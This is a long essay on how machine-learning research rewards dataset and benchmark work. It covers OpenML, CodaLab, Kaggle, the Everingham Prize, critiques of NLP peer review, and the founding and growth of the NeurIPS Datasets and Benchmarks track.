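Some researchers tried to build tools that would give people credit for sharing their work. *OpenML* (Vanschoren, van Rijn and colleagues, 2014) described a free website for sharing data, programs and results. The paper began with Galileo, who announced a discovery about Saturn as an anagram so that he could prove he was first without helping his rivals. Scientists gave up such secrecy when publishing became the way to earn a reputation. Vanschoren and colleagues reasoned that researchers would share their data and code online only if that earned them a reputation too.

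OpenML keeps separate records of four things:

- A dataset, for which the uploader can name the authors and other contributors, choose a licence and say how to cite it.
- A task, which fixes what to predict from a dataset and how to split it into training and test examples.
- A flow, which is a program or a sequence of processing steps that can carry out a task. It has its own authors and licence.
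- A run, which is one use of a flow on a task. The user uploads the predictions and OpenML calculates the scores.

The site links every run to its task, its flow and the person who uploaded it, so it can count how often people have used each dataset or program. If forty people try their programs on a hospital's data, the hospital's researchers can point to forty runs even if nobody writes a paper. Each dataset's page ranks the flows people have run on it by accuracy, so the top flow's author gets noticed. The site also keeps failed experiments, which journals rarely print.

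OpenML's attribution fields, licences, version numbers and comparison pages were working by 2014. Vanschoren and colleagues promised reuse counts that year, and OpenML later added them. They also planned "studies", online pages that would gather all the runs behind a paper, which OpenML later introduced as named collections of runs or tasks. They wanted each study to generate a list of references to everything it used, which would have turned reuse into citations. They also planned a leaderboard that would credit anyone who had ever been in the top three, so that people whose ideas had led to the winning program would remain visible.

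Run counts are easy to inflate. OpenML's plug-ins let one person easily submit thousands of runs, so a small, convenient dataset can collect more runs than an important one that takes a week to process. Vanschoren and colleagues hoped that employers would come to respect such measures, and pointed to physics, where heavily cited preprints (papers posted online before a journal accepts them) already helped people get jobs. But those physicists were still being judged on citations to papers, whereas employers would have to accept OpenML's measures as a new unit of credit.

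### CodaLab and Kaggle

Microsoft and Stanford University launched CodaLab in 2013, ten years before it had a journal paper. It was built for running competitions and keeping "worksheets", records of an analysis that other people could run again. ChaLearn, an organisation that runs machine-learning challenges, joined in 2014, and the University of Paris-Saclay has led the competitions side since 2015 under Isabelle Guyon, a professor of artificial intelligence. The site is free for organisers, who supply the data and a scoring program, while CodaLab runs the leaderboard. Since 2016, entrants have also been able to submit code, which CodaLab runs under the same conditions for everyone.

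Researchers used CodaLab heavily long before they could cite a journal article about it. It had 10,000 users and 480 competitions in December 2017, and more than 50,000 users and 1,000 competitions by August 2020. One contest, on finding liver tumours in scans, had over 4,000 participants. To keep the site running, the staff had by March 2022 moved it to new storage in two buildings and doubled its graphics processors to 20, with money from French public bodies and ChaLearn. They had also been building a successor, Codabench, since 2019.

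The paper appeared in 2023 in JMLR's software track. It has nine authors and is six pages long, according to the reference that CodaLab asks users to cite. Its JMLR number begins with 21, which means it was submitted in 2021, so reviewing and revision took perhaps two of the ten years, and nobody had submitted the paper during the other eight. Guyon had been well known since the 1990s for helping to invent support vector machines, a popular classification method, and could wait. An engineer or doctoral student who worked on the site in 2014 and left in 2018 needed the paper more but could not list it on a job application.

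Kaggle, a company founded in 2010, relies much less on papers. Entrants in its competitions upload predictions, which Kaggle scores on part of the test data for a public leaderboard and on the rest for the final ranking. The best entrants usually win cash, and many more win medals, which count towards titles such as Expert, Master and Grandmaster. Under the scheme Kaggle introduced in 2016, a competitor needed five gold medals, at least one won without teammates, to become a Grandmaster.

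Kaggle also has an explicit rule for sharing credit, which academic authorship lacks. Its 2015 ranking formula divides the points for a finishing place by the square root of the team's size, so each member of a team of four gets half the points a lone entrant would. The points also fade over time, whereas four co-authors can each list the whole paper on their CVs permanently.

Kaggle gives competition hosts a ready-made leaderboard, a large crowd and, in many competitions, the right to use the winning code. When the ImageNet team handed three of their challenges to Kaggle in 2017, Li and Deng's slides listed more than a million Kaggle members, 276 commercial competitions and 1,919 student ones. Vanschoren and colleagues objected that Kaggle set entrants against each other, since they typically kept their code private until a competition ended. Kaggle's 2016 scheme gave no medals for hosting.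 This may not matter to a company that wants the solution, but an academic who spends months preparing a competition still needs a paper to get credit for the work. Kaggle later extended medals to people who publish datasets, awarding them according to other users' votes.

### A prize for service

Mark Everingham, a British computer-vision researcher, ran PASCAL VOC for years and died in 2012 at about 39. *Mark Everingham, 1973–2012*, by Jelena Havelka, John Everingham and Andrew Zisserman, collects tributes from people who knew him. One colleague credited him, more than anyone else, with bringing rigorous testing to the field, and said he drew attention to the people whose algorithms he evaluated "rather than to himself". Another was surprised that he was not better known. Tributes are usually generous, but these describe the specific problem that good organisers bring recognition to other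 people.

The computer-vision community set up a yearly prize in his memory. The IEEE PAMI Technical Committee, in *For Contributions to the Computer Vision Community*, offers it for a "selfless contribution of significant benefit" to other researchers. Its examples include running a challenge, releasing a dataset or software, writing a textbook, and comparing many existing methods. Winners get $3,000 and a plaque. People can nominate themselves, and the judges consider four things:

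- how much the work helped and how many people it helped
- how much time and effort it took
- how far the candidate tried to meet other researchers' needs, especially needs that others had overlooked
- how long the benefit has lasted or should last

Citation counts ignore the second of these completely.

The committee made 25 awards from 2013 to 2025. Eleven were for datasets or challenges, seven for software, six for running conferences, summer schools and the like, and one for a widely used model of the human body. ImageNet won in 2016. The Pioneer Centre for AI (2026) announced another award in September 2026, for the organisers of a long series of contests on telling apart similar things, such as bird species. The centre's director was one of the winning team's leaders.

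Aishwarya Agrawal, an assistant professor at Mila, a research institute in Montreal, won the prize for a series of challenges on answering questions about images. Mila (2025) called the prize one of the most prestigious in computer vision. The institute had an obvious reason to praise it, but an award that an employer publicizes has some value for a researcher's career.

The award often comes late. The makers of Labeled Faces in the Wild, a face-recognition dataset from 2007, won in 2019, and the organisers of a video-search evaluation that began in 2003 won in 2018. The rules favour people in the earlier stages of their careers, but they also reward lasting use, which takes years to demonstrate. Choosing whom to name is also difficult. The Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems (2025) noted that the award for the body model went to the people named on the original paper, although many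 more had helped to spread the technology.

The same committee gives the Longuet-Higgins Prize to CVPR papers of any kind that have had a significant impact over the previous ten years. The 2009 ImageNet paper won it in 2019. A dataset can therefore win computer vision's highest honours for research as well as its prize for service, at least if it is as successful as ImageNet.

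## 2017 to 2021: the case that reviewing and prestige favour models over data

In the decade after Wagstaff complained that reviewers wanted new algorithms or new theory, other researchers made the same complaint. By 2021 they were arguing both that reviewers marked down papers without a better score or a new method, and that colleagues and employers gave more prestige to people who built models than to people who collected data. Most of the evidence for both claims is testimony.

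### Reviewing by rule of thumb

Much of the argument took place in natural language processing (NLP), the study of programs that handle human language. NLP researchers need large amounts of labelled text, and by then most used machine learning. Their conferences, including ACL (the annual meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics) and EMNLP (Empirical Methods in Natural Language Processing), work much like NeurIPS.

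Rogers and Augenstein (2020), in *What Can We Do to Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, blamed bad reviews on the impossible task of finding the best quarter of a conference's submissions. Papers near the cut-off differ very little in merit, and they also differ in kind. One paper has an incomplete evaluation and another has a narrow application, and nobody can say which fault is worse. Their article in The Gradient, *How Can We Improve Peer Review in NLP?*, described a 2014 NeurIPS experiment in which two groups of reviewers judged the same tenth of the submissions and disagreed about 57% of the accepted papers. If both groups had picked a quarter at random, the figure would have been about 75%.

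Reviewers are also in a hurry, so they fall back on rules of thumb. The best known is "reject if not state of the art", which means recommending rejection if a new method doesn't beat the best published score. People who propose a new method should show that it has some advantage, but as Rogers and Augenstein pointed out, the advantage could be that the method runs faster, needs less data or is easier to interpret. They also thought the rule encouraged an arms race in data and computing power.

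A paper that introduces a dataset has no winning score to report. Rogers and Augenstein wrote that reviewers routinely rejected papers about datasets and other language resources "simply for being resource papers". Several of the other habits on their list would also hurt people who make datasets:

- Reviewers treated work on languages other than English as narrow, although a dataset in a neglected language may be valuable because nobody else has made one.
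- They were suspicious of papers without deep learning, the use of large neural networks.
- They criticised a dataset for not being the largest of its kind.
- They looked for obvious ways to extend a paper. Rogers and Augenstein suspected that this was why EMNLP accepted 24.6% of long papers in 2020 but only 16.7% of short ones. It is always possible to ask the makers of a dataset for more examples.

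Rogers and Augenstein were writing from experience and gave no count of rejected resource papers, so "routinely" could mean almost any number.

EMNLP's organisers had already tried to discourage these habits. In *Advice on Reviewing for EMNLP* (2020), they complained that some reviewers at earlier conferences had given low scores to any system that missed the state of the art, and told reviewers not to reject a paper for that reason alone. They also told them not to reject a paper because its method was simple, its topic was narrow or it was about a resource. The NLP researcher Sebastian Ruder summarised the list in a 2020 newsletter, *Reviewing, Taking stock, Theme papers*. He welcomed it but did not expect a blog post to change reviewing dramatically.

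ACL-IJCNLP 2021's *Reviewing Advice* went further, telling reviewers that developing datasets "is as important as modeling work". Authors could cite the advice when they replied to a review, and area chairs could ask reviewers to revise reviews that went against it. The *Instructions for Reviewers* for EACL 2021, the association's European conference, asked people nominating best papers to keep an open mind about work that "may not be the typical types", including dataset papers. The organisers had presumably seen the problem, but their instructions don't show how common it was.

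In 2021 the main NLP conferences began to share a reviewing service, ACL Rolling Review, which had its own list of 14 bad reviewing habits. In *LazyReview*, Purkayastha, Li and colleagues (2025) compared that list with EMNLP's and found that ACL Rolling Review had dropped the warning about resource papers.

Purkayastha and colleagues also made the most direct attempt to find these habits in real reviews. They used GPT-4 to search 684 reviews that the service collected in 2022 for criticisms that might match the service's list, and experts labelled 500 of these passages. The most common fault was asking for extra experiments without a good reason, followed by unsupported complaints that the work was not novel and complaints about the English.

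The study is a poor test of whether reviewers dismissed datasets. GPT-4 searched with the list that no longer mentioned resource papers, so it was not specifically told to look for such dismissals. The experts also struggled to agree on the type of fault. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the two main annotators scored only 0.31 with the service's own descriptions, and 0.52 on a later batch after the team added EMNLP's descriptions and worked examples.

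### What counts as new

Conferences also ask for novelty, which could reasonably include a new dataset. In *Expanding search in the space of empirical ML*, Woods (2018) observed that nearly every conference's call for papers used the word "novel" but that organisers rarely defined it. Woods thought people usually took it to mean a new algorithm or model.

Woods, who worked at the security company Duo Security, divided a machine-learning project into three parts. The target is the problem, including the population it concerns and the measure of success. The data are an actual sample, gathered and labelled in a particular way. The algorithm is the model and how it is trained. A researcher can learn something by varying any one of the three while holding the others fixed. Suppose a team runs a ten-year-old algorithm on records from twenty hospitals and finds that it fails at the four that use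 a different brand of scanner. Other hospitals would want to know this, but the study would not satisfy a reviewer looking for a new algorithm.

The target and the data matter to algorithmic papers too. A method that improves results on a benchmark may not help on similar problems, as Drummond's DNA example suggested, although readers assume that it would. Woods noted that academics can rarely afford to check this because data are expensive, whereas companies often collect new data continuously.

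Even conferences that accepted other kinds of work tended to require something new. Woods gave the example of the applied track at KDD, a data-mining conference. The track's 2018 call for papers invited insights into data or into the performance of existing systems, but required every paper to describe "a novel artifact that has real users".

Machine-learning researchers decide which methods work by running them on shared data, so a flaw in the data can undermine hundreds of algorithmic papers. It is therefore hard to argue that finding or fixing such a flaw belongs to some other subject. Woods conceded that machine learning is arguably the study of learning algorithms, and a defender of the conferences could say that they should therefore prefer new algorithms. That defence is weaker because the algorithms can't be judged without datasets.

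One practical remedy is to ask reviewers different questions about different kinds of paper. The chairs of COLING 2018, another NLP conference, published draft review forms for five types of paper in August 2017, as they recount in *Towards better interdisciplinary science*. The types were linguistic analysis, engineering experiments, reproductions of earlier work, resources and position papers, and the chairs added surveys after comments on the draft. Each paper's topic, not its type, determined who reviewed it, so translation experts, for example, could still judge a translation dataset.

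Rogers and Augenstein praised these forms and wanted conferences to go further, with separate acceptance quotas and best-paper awards for each type. They were much less keen on *Findings of EMNLP*, a companion volume that the conference started in 2020 for sound papers that missed the main programme. The main conference accepted 22.4% of submissions and *Findings* another 15.5%, including Rogers and Augenstein's own paper. They feared that reviewers would relegate unfashionable work to the new volume and that hiring committees would always regard it as second-rate, and a separate outlet for datasets faces the same risk.

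### How reviewing could steer the choice of project

A small model shows how much these habits might matter to someone choosing what to work on. Its numbers are illustrative and don't come from any conference's records.

Suppose a researcher can spend 6 months on a new method, with a 25% chance that a conference accepts the paper, or 12 months on a dataset, with a 15% chance. The method yields an expected 0.042 accepted papers per month (0.25 ÷ 6), about 3.3 times the dataset's 0.0125 (0.15 ÷ 12).

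For a doctoral student, the gap is wider than it may look. In four years, a student could try eight method projects or four dataset projects. The chance of finishing with no accepted paper is about 10% with methods (0.75⁸) and 52% with datasets. That risk might deter even a student who would much rather build datasets.

Reviewers are responsible for only part of the gap in this example. The method paper is 1.67 times as likely to be accepted and takes half as long, so writing method papers yields about 3.3 times as many acceptances in the same time. If reviewers gave both papers a 25% chance, method papers would still yield twice as many acceptances because they take half the time. The table lists some changes that would close or narrow the gap.

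| Illustrative project | Chance of acceptance | Months | Expected papers per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method | 25% | 6 | 0.042 |
| Dataset | 15% | 12 | 0.0125 |
| Dataset, with the method's chance of acceptance | 25% | 12 | 0.021 |
| Dataset, with a chance high enough to match the method | 50% | 12 | 0.042 |
| Dataset, made quickly enough to match the method | 15% | 3.6 | 0.042 |

For the two projects to be equal, reviewers would have to accept half of all dataset papers, or researchers would have to make a dataset in under four months. Or an accepted dataset paper would have to bring 3.3 times as much credit as an accepted method paper. That is possible if datasets attract enough citations, or if their makers can use them for further papers, as Li's group did with ImageNet.

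Resubmission narrows the gap. Suppose authors resubmit until a conference accepts the paper, and each new attempt takes a month of revision. The method paper then takes 9 months on average and the dataset paper nearly 18, so working on methods yields only about twice as many accepted papers per month of work. Resubmission mostly cancels the effect of harsh reviewers, but the difference in labour remains. It also takes time, which a student close to graduation may not have.

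Journals could also help dataset makers by reviewing their work earlier. Van Miltenburg (2023) proposed that the *Northern European Journal of Language Technology* should review a plan for a dataset before anyone collects the data. If the journal approved the plan, it would guarantee to publish the finished paper as long as the authors followed it. Suppose that writing a plan takes 2 of the 12 months, that the journal approves only 15% of plans, and that researchers abandon the rest. An attempt then takes 3.5 months on average, because every plan takes 2 months but only 15% lead to another 10 months of work. The yield rises to 0.043 papers per month, slightly better than the method's, because a rejection now wastes two months instead of a year, even though the reviewers are just as harsh as before.

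Reviewing a plan before the work is done suits datasets better than methods. Reviewers can judge from the plan whether a dataset would be useful and whether its makers would collect it properly, but a new method's value depends heavily on whether it works.

### Interviews with practitioners

The title of Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues (2021), *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work*, quotes an interviewee and is the best-known wording of the complaint about prestige. Between May and July 2020, this team at Google Research interviewed 53 people who were applying AI to problems such as cancer diagnosis, loans, landslides and poaching. Twenty-three were in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in Nigeria, Kenya, Ghana or Uganda, or worked mainly on projects there. Each interview lasted about 75 minutes.

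The team's main finding concerned "data cascades", in which a problem with the data causes further problems later in a project. Of the people they interviewed, 92% had experienced at least one cascade, and 45.3% two or more in a given project. In one case, patrollers disputed a model's predictions of where poachers would strike, and the data turned out to be missing most of the past attacks. In another, some people collecting wildlife data forgot to change a setting on a GPS app, so it recorded positions every hour instead of every five minutes, which made the data useless for the model. The slowest cascades took two or three years to appear, usually after the system was in use.

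Several interviewees explained why they and their colleagues neglected data. Models brought prestige and promotion, because papers about models attracted citations, which helped people get jobs and research residencies. Nobody could easily track improvements to a dataset, let alone reward them. Clients expected a high score but were reluctant to pay for careful collection and labelling, and some teams tuned their models to look good in demonstrations.

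Training reinforced the habit, because courses used small, clean datasets, including some from the UCI repository, and taught very little about collecting data. Yet 74% of the interviewees had to collect data from scratch, and many admitted they were unprepared. An American academic told the team that computer scientists "are never trained" to think about data collection.

Sambasivan and colleagues attributed some cascades to "conflicting reward systems", which affected 32.1% of interviewees. This figure reflects a serious problem with rewards for the nurses, patrollers and farmers whom projects relied on for data, not with academic credit or conference reviewing. These workers often got extra work without adequate pay. An Indian community health worker told a start-up founder that the salary was 3,000 rupees a month whether or not the data were good.

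The interviews are good evidence that practitioners in several countries believed that models brought more recognition, but much weaker evidence about publishing. Only nine of the 53 interviewees worked in academia, while 28 worked at start-ups and 16 at large companies. The interviewers asked everyone about incentives, so interviewees may not have raised the subject themselves, and the paper doesn't report how many complained about prestige. The 92% figure isn't a substitute for that number, because data from hospitals and forests would cause problems even if collecting them were well rewarded.

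Sambasivan and colleagues nevertheless sensibly suggested that employers count data collection, documentation and repairs to datasets in promotion decisions, as they already count good software engineering. In *Data Cascades in Machine Learning*, a summary for Google's research blog, Sambasivan (2021) also called on conferences to welcome empirical work on data in their tracks.

### Values in published papers

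Other researchers looked for the same attitudes in published papers. In *Do Datasets Have Politics?* (2021), Morgan Klaus Scheuerman, Emily Denton and Alex Hanna collected about 500 computer-vision datasets and analysed 114 of the papers that introduced them. They recorded what each paper reported about collecting and labelling the data, and looked for recurring themes in what the dataset makers treated as good practice.

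They concluded that dataset makers valued efficiency over care, and general-purpose data over data tied to a particular setting. Makers also preferred to appear impartial rather than explain how their own point of view had shaped the data, and they valued model work over data work. The last finding is striking because one would expect people who chose to make datasets to be the most likely to defend data work.

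There are at least two explanations. The makers may have found the details of data collection uninteresting, or they may have found them very interesting but used their limited pages for a section on models because they expected reviewers to prefer it. Readers can't distinguish between these explanations from the finished papers. Only the second involves reviewers, and interviews with the makers or drafts from before submission would test it better.

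Abeba Birhane and colleagues applied a similar method to machine learning as a whole in *The Values Encoded in Machine Learning Research* (2022). They annotated 100 highly cited papers from ICML and NeurIPS line by line and identified 59 values that their authors appealed to. Performance, generalisation (working well on new cases), efficiency and novelty were among the most common. Only 15 of the papers explained how the project met a social need, and only one discussed possible harms.

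This supports the complaint by Woods, and by Rogers and Augenstein, that successful papers advertise performance and novelty. It doesn't show that the advertising made them successful, because Birhane and colleagues didn't compare them with rejected or rarely cited papers. If those papers stressed performance just as often, the emphasis would be a convention of the field and would not explain which papers did well.

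### Do these attitudes amount to a penalty?

None of these studies measured whether dataset papers are less likely to be accepted, or are cited less, than equally good algorithmic papers. The interviews recorded attitudes, and the studies of published text recorded what authors chose to emphasise. A penalty in acceptance or citations could exist without being very visible in either. Researchers could also look down on data work and still accept and cite dataset papers because they need the data.

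Ruder, who wanted reviewers to treat resource papers better, thought that such papers generally had more impact than a small improvement to a model. But the practitioners whom Sambasivan and colleagues interviewed thought citations came from models. They could both be right if Ruder had successful datasets in mind and the practitioners were thinking of routine data work that never becomes a paper.

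NeurIPS accepted only a handful of papers a year about new datasets before 2021, but that could mean either that reviewers rejected many or that hardly anyone submitted them. *Program Chairs' Report on Peer Review at ACL 2023* (Rogers, Karpinska and colleagues, 2023) offers better evidence because it draws on the records of an entire conference. An experiment would be more convincing still, because it could rule out differences in quality between papers. A conference could send the same dataset papers to two groups of reviewers, give one group a form written for resources and the other its general form, and compare the scores.

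Attitudes can affect what researchers do even if reviewers don't penalise dataset papers. If everyone believes that reviewers accept 15% of dataset papers when they accept 25%, people will make fewer datasets than they otherwise would, but the conference's records will still look fair. The interviews are therefore better evidence for this kind of discouragement than for biased reviewing.

### The argument in 2024 and 2026

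Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) later extended the complaint about state-of-the-art results to methods themselves. In *Position: Embracing Negative Results in Machine Learning*, they argued that conferences should publish more papers about new methods that fail to beat existing ones. Because a paper's significance is hard to judge, reviewers rely on its score instead. Researchers then avoid risky ideas, and different teams waste time and computing power on the same failures because nobody published the first one. Karl and colleagues admitted that reviewers had rejected some of their papers for lacking competitive results.

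Another of their examples applies to shared resources. Re-implementing existing methods and comparing them carefully would benefit the field, but researchers have little incentive to do it because they have a much better chance of publishing a new method. Like the other authors, they offered no acceptance figures. On their account, though, the main divide is between papers with a winning score and papers without one. This puts researchers whose original methods come second at a disadvantage along with people who make datasets, and favours those with enough computing power to come first.

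Research on self-driving cars is a good test of the idea that weak rewards keep people from making datasets. For *Autonomous Driving Research Requires a Community-Driven Data Paradigm* (2026), Yoo, Huang and colleagues searched for papers that introduced new driving data from real roads. They started with more than 26,000 papers that cited one of five popular driving datasets, used a language model to pick out likely candidates, and checked those by hand. They found about 640 such papers from 2012 to 2026, with data from nearly 50 countries.

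A great many researchers still made datasets, even in a subject where that means fitting a car with sensors and driving it around. But most of these datasets attracted few users, and a handful account for the overwhelming majority of citations. Yoo and colleagues blamed this partly on incentives. Algorithm developers prefer well-known benchmarks because they can easily compare results and know what reviewers will expect. Neglected datasets are also hard to find, and their download links break after students graduate.

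Yoo and colleagues agreed that some neglected datasets are probably worse than popular ones, but they showed that neglected data can be useful. They tested a recent model that interprets images on 800 frames from a little-used northern European dataset that includes a lot of bad weather. The model recognised light fog in 56% of the daytime frames but only 9% of those taken at night. This is one dataset, chosen by researchers who were arguing for a position, so it doesn't show how many of the other 600 or so deserve more attention.

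Yoo and colleagues wrote that recognition comes almost entirely through publication, so work on labelling, software tools and maintenance goes unnoticed. They proposed a shared platform that would count downloads and collect users' ratings, but acknowledged that these might not be enough and that researchers "may still prioritize algorithm papers over data contributions". They had not measured whether this would happen. They said the platform could not change incentives unless conferences, journals and employers also valued data work.

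Yoo and colleagues also propose reducing the work each group has to do. One group usually collects the data, labels them, designs the benchmark and maintains all of it. Under the proposal, one group could contribute raw recordings and another could contribute labels, with separate recognition for each. If that split a 12-month project into two 6-month ones, and each half had the same chance of acceptance as a method paper, the dataset makers in the model above would do as well as the people who work on methods. Reviewers would have to accept labels for somebody else's recordings as a contribution in their own right.

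## 2021 to 2023: NeurIPS opens a track for datasets and benchmarks

In April 2021 NeurIPS announced a separate track for papers about data. Its founders were Joaquin Vanschoren of Eindhoven University of Technology, who had led the 2014 paper on OpenML, and Serena Yeung of Stanford University. The people they thanked for comments on the announcement included Olga Russakovsky, who had worked on ImageNet; Isabelle Guyon, who led CodaLab's competitions; and Emily Denton, who had studied how datasets get made.

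### The founders' reasons

Vanschoren and Yeung wrote in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (2021) that recent NeurIPS conferences had accepted fewer than five papers a year that proposed new datasets, and only about ten that systematically compared algorithms across many datasets. Vanschoren's later slides, *Benchmarking (in) AI research*, give the figures as 4 and 10 out of 1,903 accepted papers, less than 1%. The slides date these figures to 2021, but they are probably from 2020, since Analytics India Magazine put the main track's acceptances in 2021 at 2,344.

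Vanschoren and Yeung blamed publishing incentives and reviewing rules. A state-of-the-art result on a popular dataset helped a paper get accepted, while evaluations on lesser-known real-world data were harder to publish. The reviewing rules suited papers about algorithms. Datasets often can't be reviewed double-blind, and nobody asked reviewers to check how the authors had collected the data or whether it would stay available.

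They didn't say how many dataset papers had been submitted. Four acceptances from 16 submissions would be about the same rate as for other papers, while four from 100 would be far lower. Vanschoren claimed in his slides that most good work of this kind had been rejected only because of problems with hosting and access, but gave no numbers.

The new track's first deadline was 7 June, about two months after the announcement. *Updates on the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track* (Vanschoren, Xenochristou and Yeung, 2021) lists more than 60 papers accepted from that round. Few teams can build and document a dataset in two months, so most of the accepted projects had presumably started before the track existed. Researchers were already making a fair number of datasets, but either they weren't submitting them to NeurIPS or the conference was rejecting them.

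Vanschoren had tried to create a new form of credit with OpenML by counting how often people reused a dataset. According to the slides, such new incentives are difficult, and the field needed "new (old) incentives: NeurIPS papers!" The founders of JMLR's software track had reasoned the same way in 2007.

### Rules made for data

In the track's first call for papers, NeurIPS (2021) replaced double-blind review with single-blind review, in which reviewers know who the authors are. Datasets are often hosted on a laboratory's website or under a named account, and moving several terabytes to an anonymous server just for the reviewers may be impractical. But single-blind review lets reviewers favour famous names, as Merton would have predicted. NeurIPS reduced this risk in 2022 by letting authors submit anonymously if reviewers could judge the work equally well that way.

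Alongside the nine-page paper, authors also had to submit an account of how they had collected and organised the data, what it contained, and how people should and shouldn't use it. Without this, a reviewer can't tell, for example, whether a set of medical scans came from one hospital or fifty. NeurIPS recommended existing templates such as datasheets for datasets, a list of questions about a dataset's origin and purpose, but let authors choose their own format.

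The access rules were aimed at datasets that are described in a paper but that other researchers can't easily get. Researchers had to be able to get a dataset without writing to the professor in charge, and any code they needed had to be open source. Authors had to choose a licence. They could delay release for up to a year after the submission deadline if they had a good reason. From the second round, NeurIPS made an exception for sensitive data such as medical records, where users may have to prove their credentials first. The procedure for getting access had to be quick, open to a large part of the public and guaranteed to last for many years.

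Finally, authors had to submit a plan for hosting and maintaining the data, and accept responsibility if it violated anyone's rights. The maintenance requirement was the weakest of the rules, because the upkeep came after publication and the call set no penalty for people who stopped. Several years later, Vanschoren acknowledged in slides that "quite a few" of the track's datasets and benchmarks were no longer accessible.

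The first year also had two deadlines, in June and August. A team told on 28 July that its paper had been rejected could fix the major problems and resubmit to new reviewers by 27 August, with a note on what it had changed. A rejection therefore delayed a dataset paper by about a month instead of a year. In 2022, NeurIPS dropped the second deadline and gave authors more time to discuss their papers with reviewers, which helps a paper that is nearly good enough but not one that needs new labels.

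The track accepted more than new datasets. Its first round included simulators for training game-playing programs, a leaderboard for Romanian, a study of wrong labels in well-known test sets, and a datasheet for BookCorpus, a collection of books that other people had assembled years earlier. The last two repaired existing resources, work that researchers had long complained brought no credit. The 2023 call for papers added in-depth analyses of competitions, written by their organisers or entrants (NeurIPS, 2023).

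### Submissions, acceptances and awards

*Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Datasets and Benchmarks Track Papers* (Vanschoren and Yeung, 2021) reports that the track received 484 submissions in its first year and accepted 174. By its rough classification, 55% of the accepted papers introduced datasets, 20% benchmarks and 25% both. About 140 papers therefore introduced a new dataset, compared with about four in earlier years. Some of them would otherwise have appeared at other conferences, so the increase overstates how much new work the track prompted, but the venue also matters for credit.

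| Year | Submitted | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 484 | 174 | 36.0% | 548 |
| 2022 | 447 | 163 | 36.5% | 1,064 |
| 2023 | 987 | 322 | 32.6% | 1,503 |

The 2022 figures come from the chairs' report, NeurIPS (2022), and the 2023 figures from a conference fact sheet, NeurIPS (2023), which gives the track's 2022 submissions as 487 instead of 447. By either count, submissions to the track at least doubled in 2023, while submissions to the whole conference grew by less than 40%. The track received 1,820 submissions in 2024 and 1,995 in 2025, according to NeurIPS (2025). Its submissions fell slightly in 2022, although the same source describes them as doubling every year through 2024.

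The track does not fully explain the jump in 2023. ChatGPT had appeared in November 2022 and researchers were suddenly keen to test language models, so some of those tests would have been written even without the track. One of the track's two outstanding papers that year was a set of tests of how far people can trust GPT models, and the other was a dataset for climate simulation.

In 2023 the main track accepted 26.1% of submissions, about 6.5 percentage points less than the dataset track, though the gap alone doesn't show that the dataset track's reviewers were more lenient.

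The track gave two best-paper awards in its first year. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), in *Announcing the NeurIPS 2021 Award Recipients*, explain that the track's advisory board voted on a shortlist based on reviewers' scores. One award went to ATOM3D, a collection of benchmark datasets on the three-dimensional structure of molecules. The other went to Bernard Koch, Emily Denton and colleagues for their study of how researchers reuse datasets. They found that most communities were concentrating on fewer datasets over time, with new ones finding it harder to gain acceptance, and that the datasets in use came from a handful of elite institutions.

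### One volume or two

The 174 papers from 2021 appeared in the *Proceedings of the Neural Information Processing Systems Track on Datasets and Benchmarks*, a new publication that had its own website and started at volume 1. Authors presented them at the same conference as the main-track papers, but a correct citation had to name the new publication instead of the main conference proceedings.

The separate volume could matter a good deal for credit, because employers go by venue names. A committee that knows the main volume may not recognise the other one, or may assume that NeurIPS uses it for lesser papers. The founders had wanted dataset makers to earn credit through NeurIPS papers, and a separate volume left room for doubt about whether these were NeurIPS papers at all.

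The 2022 call for papers (NeurIPS, 2022), for submissions that June, still promised the track separate proceedings. By the time the chairs announced the accepted papers, the NeurIPS board had agreed to publish the track and the main conference in a single volume. The chairs also mixed the track's posters in with the main conference's, with stickers to help people find them. The 2021 papers stayed in their separate proceedings, and NeurIPS's *Datasets and Benchmarks* page still links to a separate site for that year.

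Authors evidently still worry about it. In its list of questions and answers for the 2026 track, NeurIPS (2026) begins with whether accepted papers will appear in "exactly the same proceedings" as main-track papers. (They will.)

### Should datasets have a track of their own?

A dedicated track lets organisers choose reviewers and review questions that suit datasets and benchmarks. It may also make this work seem second class, or give main-track reviewers an excuse to reject it.

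In *Strengthening Subcommunities*, Peng, Forde and colleagues (2022) made the general case for reviewing different kinds of papers separately. They argued that large conferences give reviewers one generic form for every paper, so each reviewer falls back on a personal idea of what counts as a contribution. A study of how neural networks learn should be judged on its insight, and a new network design on whether it improves results. Smaller groups could write their own forms, and their reviewers might be more careful because they would have to face the authors again. Peng and colleagues used the NeurIPS track as an example, saying that its reviewers had moved from asking whether a paper beats a benchmark to asking what the benchmark is for. This was a reasonable hope more than a finding, since they were writing after only one year of the track and cited no reviews.

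According to Vanschoren's slides, the hardest part was holding papers to the main track's standard, because the new track's reviewers were less experienced. Vanschoren argued that the same standard was necessary because data work "can't be 2nd order citizens". A new track can quickly write better questions for reviewers, but it takes years for reviewers to gain experience with many datasets.

Some NLP researchers had argued against separate tracks and outlets before the NeurIPS track existed. Rogers and Augenstein worried that hiring committees would look down on a separate outlet such as *Findings of EMNLP*. The review forms that COLING introduced in 2018 avoided this risk by giving resource papers their own questions without putting them in a separate track, a distinction the chairs stressed in *Towards better interdisciplinary science*.

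Some signs suggest that a separate track draws work away from the main one. NeurIPS continued to accept dataset papers in the main track, but advised authors that a paper whose main contribution was a dataset was "ideally reviewed" in the new one. In 2023 it added that it could not transfer papers from the main track, so authors who chose the wrong track had to submit again elsewhere. NeurIPS's *Reflecting on the 2025 Review Process from the Datasets and Benchmarks Chairs* (2025) acknowledged that the boundary between the tracks is not always obvious. When the organisers renamed the track in 2026, NeurIPS (2026) said that the wider scope would suit work previously submitted to the main track.

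The main track also honored work on evaluation in 2021, when two of the six papers that won its Outstanding Paper Award were on that subject. One showed how to compare reinforcement-learning algorithms (programs that learn by trial and error) more rigorously, and the other introduced a measure of how closely machine-written text resembles human text. Neither was a dataset, and reviewers had already accepted both, so they are weak evidence of how the typical submission fared. Still, they suggest that main-track judges don't only admire new models.

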